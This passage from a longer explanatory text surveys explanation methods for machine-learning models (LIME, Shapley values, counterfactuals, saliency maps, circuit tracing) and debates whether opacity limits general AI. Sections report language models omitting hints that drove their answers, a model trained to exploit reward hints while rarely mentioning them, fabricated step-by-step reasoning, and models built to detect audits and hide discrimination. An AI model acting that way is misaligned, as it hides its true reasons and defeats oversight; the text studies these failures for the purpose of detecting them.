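| Normal model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations should have revealed the bias, since they highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease. But adding them regained only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the clinicians didn't know that AI models could have such biases, so training might help.

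In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone. The losses came mostly in tasks that involved choosing among options, as a judge or loan officer does. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no detectable difference. The experiments varied widely, so some kinds of explanation may still help in some settings. But an institution shouldn't assume that explanations will enable its staff to catch a model's mistakes.

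### Choosing by type of task

For decisions about credit, benefits or bail that rely on tables of records, readable models are the better default because they are usually almost as accurate as opaque ones, people can check their own entries, and the institution may never learn about some of its mistakes. A lender that wants to use an opaque model should have to show how much more accurate it is than the best readable one, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require. Even then, the choice between two models in the same Rashomon set can decide whether someone gets a loan, and the lender should admit that.

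If a model trained on hospital records will guide treatment, doctors should first read it for patterns like the asthma rule, because the records mix the effects of illness with those of care. A trial should then compare patients' outcomes with and without the model, since reading alone can't show that the remaining patterns are safe to act on.

For medical images, the case for well-tested models is stronger than the case for readable ones. Opaque networks are far more accurate than any rule list could be, doctors can often confirm the diagnosis later, and the Swedish trial shows that researchers can test such a system on a large scale. A hospital still needs to check the network on its own equipment and patients.

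Decisions that depend on long texts, such as a prisoner's file or an asylum claim, are the hardest. No fully readable model can do the work well, and any model is hard to test because nobody can easily run a trial or confirm the right answer afterwards. Neither side has shown that a machine should make these decisions. An official could use a language model to find relevant passages and then read them herself, though she would have to search the rest of the file to know what the model had missed.

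## Explaining an opaque model after the fact

A lender that chooses a neural network over a readable model still owes refused applicants the true reasons, and a hospital will want to know whether its network uses the lungs or the lettering on an X-ray. Both would have to rely on after-the-fact explanations, which come from a separate method or from the model itself. An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the output. A plausible explanation can easily be unfaithful, because it only has to sound right to somebody who doesn't know what the model did.

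### A simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which can explain a single output of any model. It needs no access to the model's parameters, only the ability to run it:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies, each with some parts removed at random, and run the model on all of them.
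3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum with only a few terms to the model's outputs on these copies.
5. Report the terms of the sum as the importance of the parts.

Suppose a network gives the two-word film review "not bad" a 70% chance of being positive. Keeping or removing each word gives only four versions of the text, so LIME can try them all.

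| Words left in | Network's estimate | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 70% | 52.5% |
| not | 40% | 57.5% |
| bad | 10% | 27.5% |
| (none) | 50% | 32.5% |

If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 32.5%, adds 25 points for "not" and subtracts 5 for "bad". A reader would conclude that "bad" counted slightly against the review, yet deleting it would lower the network's estimate from 70% to 40%. The effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is present, which no sum of separate terms can express. The result also depends on how much more weight LIME gives to close copies. If the one-word versions count half as much as the original, and the empty one a quarter as much, the term for "bad" changes from −5 points to about +7.

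A text of 20 words has about a million versions, so LIME tries only a random sample of them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that a simple sum may not be faithful to the model even near the case being explained. They noted that LIME can measure how well the sum fits and could show people this figure with the explanation.

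Their experiments show that LIME can still be useful. They trained readable models that used at most ten words for any one prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. They also examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost always in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57%.

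In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it, and 12 suspected that it used the snow. After LIME highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. LIME works well for faults like this because it can remove the snow or a stray word without changing the rest of the input, and people know immediately that neither should matter.

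### Sharing out a score

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Suppose one consultant would earn 10 alone, another would earn 20 alone, and together they earn 50. If consultant 1 starts and consultant 2 joins, consultant 1 adds 10 and consultant 2 adds 40. If consultant 2 starts, consultant 2 adds 20 and consultant 1 adds 30. Under Shapley's rule, each consultant receives the average of the two amounts they add, so consultant 1 gets 20 and consultant 2 gets 30.

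With n members, the share of member i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)], summed over every group S without i

The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what i adds to that group.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to models under the name SHAP. The inputs are the members, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. They showed that SHAP is the only method of adding up separate scores that has three desirable properties: the scores sum to the gap between the output and a reference value, a missing input gets a score of zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

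For a weighted sum whose inputs are independent, each share is the parameter times the input's distance from its average. The bank in the chapter on legal rights did the same calculation when it compared the refused borrower with applicants who had only just qualified. The three differences add up to −0.62, the gap between her score and theirs. For "not bad", with the empty text as the reference, the method gives +25 percentage points to "not" and −5 to "bad". These add up exactly to the rise from 50% to 70%, but the −5 is as misleading as it was in LIME.

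### Two answers for a copied input

When inputs are related, a model's expected output with some inputs unknown is ambiguous. Suppose a model outputs the value of input 1 and ignores input 2, which is an exact copy of input 1. Each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and in the case being explained both are 1. The output is therefore 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the method divides the difference of 0.5 between the inputs.

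The marginal version of the method draws the unknown inputs from their usual range, regardless of the known inputs. The conditional version draws them only from cases that match the known inputs. If all that is known is that input 2 is 1, the marginal version still gives an expected output of 0.5. The conditional version gives 1, because input 1 is also 1 in every matching case.

| Known inputs | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
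|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, input 1 adds 0.5 in either order and input 2 adds nothing, so the shares are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever input comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.25.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue for the marginal version. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, so an explanation should describe the effect of an intervention in Pearl's sense, which means setting an input and leaving the others alone. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional version but often calculated the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version should have been the definition.

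The conditional version can produce badly wrong scores in practice. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs, but the conditional version gave scores to the other seven as well. They also point out that if each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, so all ten inputs get equal scores regardless of how the model uses them.

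The marginal version also has a weakness, which *shapr* (2025) describes. It runs the model on implausible combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, where the model's output means little in practice. In the example, it has to run the model with input 1 set to 0 and its exact copy set to 1.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on what the explanation is for. A borrower who was refused a loan needs to know which inputs the bank's model used, so the marginal version suits her. A biologist looking for genes linked to a disease may prefer the conditional version, because a model can ignore a relevant gene if another gene carries the same information.

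The difference matters when checking a model for discrimination. If a lender's model ignores ethnicity but uses a postcode that reveals it, the marginal version gives ethnicity a score of zero, while the conditional version gives it a nonzero score. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, so a lender could report whichever looks better. A regulator should ask which version the lender used.

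### The smallest change that flips the output

Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, proposed a different kind of explanation with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. A program finds one by searching for an altered case x′ that minimises:

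λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, y′ is the output the person wants, and d measures how far the altered case is from the real one. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The Viennese bank's advice about new cards and an income of about 47,600 dollars was of this kind. A debt share of about 30% would also have got the refused borrower her loan. She can use such statements without understanding the formula. But which change counts as the smallest depends on how the program compares a thousand dollars with a credit card. In a test on law students' records, one measure of distance produced a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have.

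The same test shows how such explanations can expose discrimination. The model predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. According to the explanation for one black student, the prediction would have been average if the student had been white and had scored higher on the exam, so the model evidently used race. The explanations for white students never mentioned race, although they came from the same model. An explanation that leaves out a factor is therefore no evidence that the model ignores it.

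### When following the advice doesn't help

A counterfactual explanation changes some inputs and holds the rest fixed, which people often can't do. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a loan applicant with a salary of 75,000 dollars and 25,000 in the bank. The lender requires the salary plus five times the balance to reach 225,000, and her total is 200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But if she saves 30% of her salary, a raise of 10,000 also adds 3,000 to her balance, which brings her total to 225,000.

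The refused borrower's figure of 47,600 dollars has the same fault. It assumes that debt payments would still take half of her income, so they would have to rise by 3,800 dollars a year. If they stayed at 20,000, an income of about 45,400 would be enough. The same fault can also make a change look more useful than it is. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a model recommends a higher altitude, but the lower temperature there cancels the benefit.

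They conclude that advice should come from a causal model of how one input affects another. Wachter and her co-authors had decided against requiring one, because causal models are hard to build and people also use explanations to check their records for mistakes. Each position is reasonable for its purpose. A clerk can correct a wrongly recorded number of cards without affecting anything else in the file, but a borrower who changes her circumstances usually changes several inputs at once.

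Even advice that reliably flips the output may leave the person's real prospects unchanged, a problem that *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) addresses. Suppose 100 refused applicants resemble the borrower, and 45 of them would repay. If people open cards because they have lost their jobs, and all 100 cancel their new cards, the formula will predict that about 67 will repay, but still only 45 will. The bank will lose money on these loans, and when it retrains the formula, the number of cards will count for less. The next applicant who follows the old advice may then be refused again.

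### Maps that ignore the network

A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to an image network's answer. The simplest kind calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, either layer by layer or all at once, and redrew the maps. A network with random parameters can't recognise anything, so a faithful map should change a great deal.

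Some maps barely changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps can look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, but a program can do that without any information about the network's decision.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that other methods, which leave the network's gradients unmodified, do produce different maps when the network's parameters are randomized. The choice of images also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation passed this test, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for a trained network but not for a random one. Almost any map will highlight the object in a picture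 that contains only one, so the original test may have been too harsh on some methods. A hospital should still run a version of it, with decoys in the images, before it trusts a map.

### Models built to deceive

LIME and the usual form of SHAP run a model on artificial cases, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that detected whether a case looked real or artificial. The models discriminated by race or another sensitive trait when a case looked real, and used a harmless input when it looked artificial. LIME then tended to attribute the models' decisions to the harmless input. SHAP sometimes did too, but it was harder to fool.

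*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks. More simply, an auditor can compare the model's decisions about real people, since those are the decisions in which it discriminates. The attack has to be built deliberately, so it is weak evidence of how often the methods mislead people about models that weren't designed to fool them. But a company can't clear itself of discrimination with a LIME or SHAP report alone.

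### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some scores can be useless even when everyone is honest. Consider two models that estimate the chance of repayment from income alone:

| Income in dollars | 20,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Model B | 30% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

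An applicant earns 40,000, and the reference case earns 20,000. SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the two outputs, and income is the only input, so income gets +20 points in both models. Yet a raise would help the applicant under Model A and hurt her under Model B. Anyone who has only the score must give the same answer for both models, so they will be wrong about one of them and have no better guarantee of being right than if they tossed a coin.

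The theorem extends this to many inputs, under several conditions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference cases.
- The method is linear, so when a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.
- The question is about changing an input within some range, and some reference cases lie outside that range.
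- The type of model is flexible enough to bend in many ways outside the range, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, are both complete and linear. The theorem doesn't apply to simple weighted sums, for which these methods give the right answer. It is a worst-case result, since it rules out only a guarantee that holds for every model of the type. Real networks might rarely resemble Model B, but in experiments on eight standard data sets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods can also fail on average. One study of clinical trials treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, which the theorem shows is not a safe inference.

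Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times. To find out whether a raise would help an applicant, a bank can enter salaries of 41,000, 42,000 and so on, and read off the results. This takes a computer a fraction of a second.

Correlated inputs are also hard to score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that separate scores for such inputs can fail even for very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. As a single unit, "not bad" would clearly and correctly get +20 points. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of closely correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a bank trains two equally accurate models, one of which relies mostly on income and the other mostly on spending. A faithful ranking would differ between the models, a stable one would be the same for both, and a method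 that declines to rank the two inputs is incomplete. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about borrowers, but less so for an applicant, who only needs a faithful account of the model that refused her.

### A model's account of its own reasoning

Language models can explain their own answers, either in the reasoning some models write before answering or afterwards, if asked. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how complete the reasoning written beforehand is by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint had evidently led the model to switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

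The researchers also trained a model on tasks in which it could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Training that rewards only the answer does little to make a model write down everything that led to it.

Models could easily use these hints without writing out any reasoning. Later in 2025, researchers at METR and Google DeepMind found that written reasoning is much more informative when a task is too hard for a model to do without it. A model that has to write out its calculations can't easily omit them. This makes the reasoning valuable for catching misconduct, as in the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, though the absence of a motive from the reasoning doesn't prove that the model didn't have it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's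 reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be false. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another determined that a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. It had not used this method, which is taught in schools and described many times in its training data.

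People are likely to believe such accounts. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) argues that people fill the gaps in an explanation by assuming that a machine thinks as they do. Someone who reads that a model adds by carrying the 1 will expect it to handle ten-digit sums the same way, and may be surprised when it fails.

### Tracing circuits

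The addition example came from circuit tracing, a method that follows a calculation through the network instead of relying on inputs and outputs. In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez doubts that true explanations of a neural network's outputs are possible. He argues that nobody can relate a network's parameters to its inputs in a way that makes sense, and that nobody can verify which parameters produced an output, since many different settings would work equally well. The second reason is wrong for anyone who has the network, because its parameters are stored in a file. The first fairly describes most large networks, and circuit tracing tries to solve that problem.

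Anthropic's method, published in March 2025, has four main steps:

1. Train a substitute for parts of the network that does nearly the same calculation with a large number of "features", few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers that end in 6.
2. Run a prompt and record which features become active.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and to the answer, and keep only the important connections.
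4. Change the features in the original network and check that its output changes as the diagram predicts.

The model answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed that features for Dallas had activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. Like the edited Othello boards, this result is good evidence that the model uses the features.

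Tracing can also expose false reasoning. The researchers gave the model a calculation it couldn't do, involving the cosine of a large number, and told it the answer might be 4. The model wrote out steps that led to 4. The diagram showed that it had chosen an intermediate number by working backward from the hint.

The researchers judged that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the diagrams covered only part of the calculation, and a short prompt could take hours to analyse. The diagrams also left out how the network decides which earlier words to draw on. Later in 2025, Anthropic extended the method to cover some of this, and other groups applied it to open models. OpenAI instead trained small models in which nearly all the connections were zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark in a program, the circuits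 were small enough to read in full. None of these projects produced a new success rate to compare with the earlier quarter, and models trained in OpenAI's way are far less capable than the leading systems.

### Matching methods to purposes

| Method | Purpose it can serve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Finding faults, such as reliance on a stray word | Misses inputs that work together |
| Shapley values | Naming the main reasons for a result, against a stated reference group | Unsafe as advice on what to change |
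| Counterfactual explanations | Changing a result, or spotting a wrong entry | May omit other factors and leave real prospects unchanged |
| Saliency maps | Finding faults in image models | Some maps hardly depend on the network |
| Written reasoning | Finding faults and misconduct | Often leaves out what mattered |
| Circuit tracing | Finding out how a model reaches certain kinds of answer | Slow, partial, and needs full access |

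None of these methods helps much in assigning blame for a harmful decision or in judging whether a particular output is right. A faithful explanation can show that a network's output depended on the lungs in an image, but not that the output was correct, and the experiments on clinicians in the previous chapter give little reason to expect doctors to notice when it is wrong.

The most reliable way to contest a decision is often to correct the disputed entry and run the model again. Northpointe could have done this for Glenn Rodríguez and told him his new COMPAS score without revealing any of the model's weights. The same test would work just as well on a neural network.

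## Whether the demand for explanations counts against machine learning as a route to general AI

A bank can correct a disputed entry and rerun its neural network without anyone understanding how the network works. Some critics of machine learning want that understanding too, and they take the difficulty of explaining learned models as evidence that learning can't lead to general AI. They argue that a system has to understand its subject both to explain its answers and to handle unfamiliar cases, so a system that can't explain itself won't be general either. Another worry is that models are becoming more capable faster than anyone can learn to explain them. Some people also expect laws and cautious buyers to keep opaque systems out of important work, however capable those systems become.

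### Explanation and generality as one ability

When a medical program recommends surgery, or a face-recognition system leads to a mistaken arrest, people need to know why. Darwiche wrote that answering such questions takes a model rather than a function. The function fitted to his balloon and lever was no help when somebody pinched the balloon, and it doesn't explain why equal puffs of air raise the lever by unequal amounts. A model of the mechanism would help with both. On this view, lacking such a model leaves a system unable to explain or to cope with the unexpected. Pearl's argument about causal models has much the same consequence.

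Walid Saba of Northeastern University turns the idea into a general rule in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a post on the *Communications of the ACM* blog. He imagines two robots that work out 3 × (5 + 2). One has addition defined as repeatedly adding 1 and multiplication defined as repeated addition, so it can go from 5 + 2 = 7 to 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 and list these steps as its explanation. The other has trained on many sums and looks for a similar one in its memory, which Saba compares to a "fuzzy" lookup table. It has no steps to list, and it is unreliable on sums unlike those it trained on. Saba concludes that a system can either explain, understand and generalise or do none of the three, and that neural networks will "never" manage high-level reasoning.

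The clock network from the chapter on world models doesn't fit this picture. It learned a general method instead of a lookup table, yet its only output is an hour, and Neel Nanda and colleagues had to work out the explanation themselves. A pocket calculator follows exact rules for addition and multiplication and gets sums right that nobody has typed before, but it doesn't explain its answers. Saba's first robot would also need an extra program to record its steps and put them into words, as MYCIN had. A general method gives people something to explain, but a system that gives no explanation may still have one.

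Saba supports his "never" with a sliding-tile puzzle that GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, failed to solve. He attributes the failure to the design of neural networks rather than their size, so the success of later networks counts against him. GPT-6 Astra worked out the unstated rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people did on most levels.

*Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the problem of induction. Nobody has seen the sun die, but astronomers predict that it will, because they have a theory of how stars work. Habaraduwa borrows the physicist David Deutsch's test that a good explanation should be hard to vary. A Greek myth explains winter by the goddess Demeter and a marriage contract that binds her daughter to Hades. Anyone could substitute another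 god or another contract, and the story would fit the seasons equally well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be changed so freely, since it implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter. Habaraduwa thinks this precision lets scientific theories reach beyond the data, and that fitted models can't do this. He includes readable models such as decision trees, because a tree's cut-offs don't show why a feature matters.

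The transformer that predicted planetary orbits without learning a consistent law of gravity is good evidence for Habaraduwa's view. Othello-GPT is evidence against it, because it chose correct moves on boards that can't arise in play. One of his historical examples also counts against his view. In 1801 astronomers lost sight of the asteroid Ceres, and Carl Friedrich Gauss predicted where it would reappear by fitting an equation to 22 observations. Habaraduwa contrasts this fitting with Johannes Kepler's explanation of planetary motion, but he also notes that Gauss's equation came from Kepler's laws, so the prediction relied on both theory and fitting.

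### Explaining the network and explaining the world

Treating explanation and generality as one ability also mixes up the two why-questions from the first chapter. An engineer can set a network's inputs to any value, edit its internal activity, and run the same case again. In Pearl's terms, she can perform any intervention on the network and answer counterfactual questions by replaying the case, which nobody can do with patients or borrowers.

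Suppose she trains a small network on the records from the box of lamps to predict lamp Y from lamp X. She can quickly find that its prediction for Y rises from 10% to 90% when she changes X from off to on. She then knows exactly how the output depends on the input, but not whether lamp X controls lamp Y, because the records fit either answer.

Unlike a large language model, the four-line rule list for Broward County is easy to trace and does only one thing, which is predict rearrest. It contains no account of why young men get into trouble with the police, so the ease of explaining its predictions does not show that it understands crime better than a large network does.

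### Four identical pairs of stockings

People are the strongest evidence against the view that a general intelligence must be able to explain itself. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment, disguised as a consumer survey, in which they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, possibly because they were used to looking at everything before they decided. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it might have had an effect when asked directly.

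In another of their experiments, 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description didn't measurably change how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who read it thought it made the passage more moving. Students who read a version without it predicted almost the same thing. Both groups were probably relying on common ideas about what makes a story moving. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had carried the 1 was wrong in a similar way.

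Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations where people would be wrong, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They did not claim that people can never report their reasons accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment is not a test of introspection, because introspection is about the process of deciding, not its psychological causes. Even if this is right, the objection doesn't help a refused borrower who asks a loan officer for reasons, because the borrower wants to know the causes.

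People often misreport why they acted, so an inability to explain one's own decisions can't rule out general intelligence. But the human case does support the narrower claim that general intelligence may well require an ability to explain the world, which is mostly what Pearl and Darwiche had in mind. Someone who can't say why she picked the right-hand pair of stockings can still explain why stockings tear and how to prevent it. Finding out whether learned models have this ability requires testing their causal reasoning and their performance on unfamiliar problems. A bank's difficulty in explaining why it refused an applicant is weak evidence either way.

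### The race between complexity and explanation

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, describes explanation as compression that loses information. Anything short of a complete list of a network's parameters and activity leaves something out, and people can absorb only so much detail before it confuses them. If a reader can take in only 200 words, the explanation can be no longer for a model with a trillion parameters than for one with a billion. Sarkar expects a crisis when people want more explanation of machines than they can get.

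In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes the stronger claim that some decisions of a superintelligent system could never have an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a network that judges mortgage applications on 100 features. A list of every feature and weight would be accurate but useless, while a sentence about the two most important features would leave out the other 98.

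Yampolskiy's proof comes from data compression. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one. So no method can shorten every three-bit string without giving two of them the same code, and the same is true at every length. He treats a decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a string of bits, and concludes that some decisions can't be shortened without loss.

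The counting is correct, but it applies to three bits as much as to three trillion, so it gives no reason to think that explanation gets harder as systems become more capable. It also assumes that an explanation has to preserve everything, but a statement about what would have got an applicant her loan can be exactly true of a model of any size. As Sarkar points out, engineers can model the flow of a liquid with equations that ignore its particles, and an employee can explain that she was late because her bus was cancelled. He therefore thinks it may matter less than it seems if explanations fail to keep up with model complexity. The danger is that an explanation will leave out something important. For example, Yampolskiy's other 98 features might include a postcode that stands in for race.

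Yampolskiy is more convincing about explanations that are too hard for people to follow. We can justify a chess program's queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves, but the justification for a far more capable system's decision might be too long for anyone to read. He suggests that such limits affect "all sufficiently complex intelligences", including people. If so, we should expect a general AI to be opaque, so critics can't treat opacity as a sign that a system isn't general.

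*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" that interpretability could still win. Amodei bet that within five to ten years researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI, which would reliably find problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems by 2027. Its researchers had already identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. In one exercise, a team deliberately introduced a fault into a model, and several other teams found it, some with interpretability tools. Finding faults is easier than explaining every decision, so Amodei's prediction could come true even if Yampolskiy is right.

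Capability seems to have moved faster since then. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness rose from under 1% to 81% during 2026, while the projects that followed Anthropic's first circuit tracing reported no comparable success rate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* also says that interpretability lags behind, and contrasts Amodei's prediction of five to ten years with forecasts of human-level systems as early as 2027. But there is no common scale for the two kinds of progress, and his prediction still has years to run.

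If people can't explain what a general AI has learned, they will have a strong reason to be careful about using it. That would not prevent anyone from building it, since developers usually train a network before anyone knows how to explain it.

### Whether opacity keeps systems out of use

Amodei also wrote that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings, and that in mortgage lending it is "literally a legal blocker". He gave no figures. The legal claim is too strong for the United States, where a lender must give true and specific reasons but may use any model that lets it give them.

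The evidence on adoption mostly suggests that the demand for explanations hasn't stopped machine learning from spreading. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of them for radiology, where neural networks are common. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three-quarters already used AI, and 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used. The survey shows that many firms will use systems they don't fully understand, but many of those uses were low-stakes, so it doesn't show that banks leave loan decisions to opaque networks. Public bodies have also been willing to use such systems, including COMPAS and the Dutch childcare model.

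Sarkar predicted that customers would choose a cheaper or better-performing model over a more explainable one. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, the researcher Sayash Kapoor defends that choice. He warns against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that nobody can responsibly use a system without fully understanding its internals, and says that people judge most technologies by whether they work reliably. This is a good defence of tested systems, but many authorised medical devices are on the market with no published clinical validation.

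A complete ban on opaque systems in lending would restrict their use without reducing their capabilities. A system could meet the standard in OpenAI's Charter without a licence to practise medicine. A ban might slow development by reducing revenue, though Sarkar notes that people use most technology for low-stakes work.

An opaque system could also help a bank meet the demand for explanations. A language model could write the code that fits a simple loan formula, and the bank could then check the formula and use only that to make decisions. Nobody could trace exactly why the language model had chosen the formula's inputs, but the same is true of a human statistician. Each applicant could get an exact account of her score, though staff would still have to look for mistakes such as a badly chosen target.

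### Learners joined to solvers

Other researchers want systems that learn but also reason with explicit models. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, divides much of AI into learners and solvers. A learner fits a function to data or experience. A solver takes a description of a problem, such as the possible actions and the goal, and computes an answer without training. He compares learners to the fast, intuitive system that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in human thought, and solvers to the slow, deliberate one.

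On Atari video games, a learner called DQN and a solver called IW(1) performed about equally well. DQN needed long training but then played quickly, while IW(1) needed no training but took half a second to choose each move in one version. IW(1) also planned with the game's own simulator, and outside games someone usually has to build a simulator first.

A good model can give a solver both generality and clear explanations. Suppose a robot has to put block A on block B, and either may have other blocks on top of it. Only a few facts matter, mainly how many blocks are above A and how many are above B. A plan that clears both blocks and then moves A onto B works for stacks of any height, and each step has an obvious reason. The hard part is learning from a camera image that "above" is the relation that matters. Geffner lists discovering such variables among the main unsolved problems.

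AlphaZero already combines the two methods. Its search uses a neural network to consider possible moves, and the network then trains on the results of the search. If the search finds a forced checkmate, the sequence of moves is a full justification. More often it stops earlier and relies on the network's estimate that a position is, say, 70% likely to lead to a win. The search doesn't show why the network made that estimate, so the combined system is still partly opaque.

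Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. One example is AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, its language model might suggest marking the midpoint of the third side. A symbolic program then proves that the line to the midpoint divides the triangle into two identical halves, so the angles match. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. A reader can check every step of its proofs, but not why the language model suggested the midpoint.

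A year later, a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad while writing its proofs in ordinary language. That level of performance therefore did not require the symbolic program. But the program guaranteed that each step followed from the last, whereas human graders had to check Gemini's proofs.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, proposed a more ambitious design in 2025 called Scientist AI, mainly for safety. In the statement launching his nonprofit, LawZero, he warned that the most advanced systems were already showing signs of deception and self-preservation. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that agency depends on intelligence, goals, and the means to act. They want to build a system with a great deal of intelligence but little of the other two.

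Bengio's design has one part that proposes theories to explain the data and another that uses them to answer questions. Each theory has a probability, and the system combines their predictions:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory), summed over the theories

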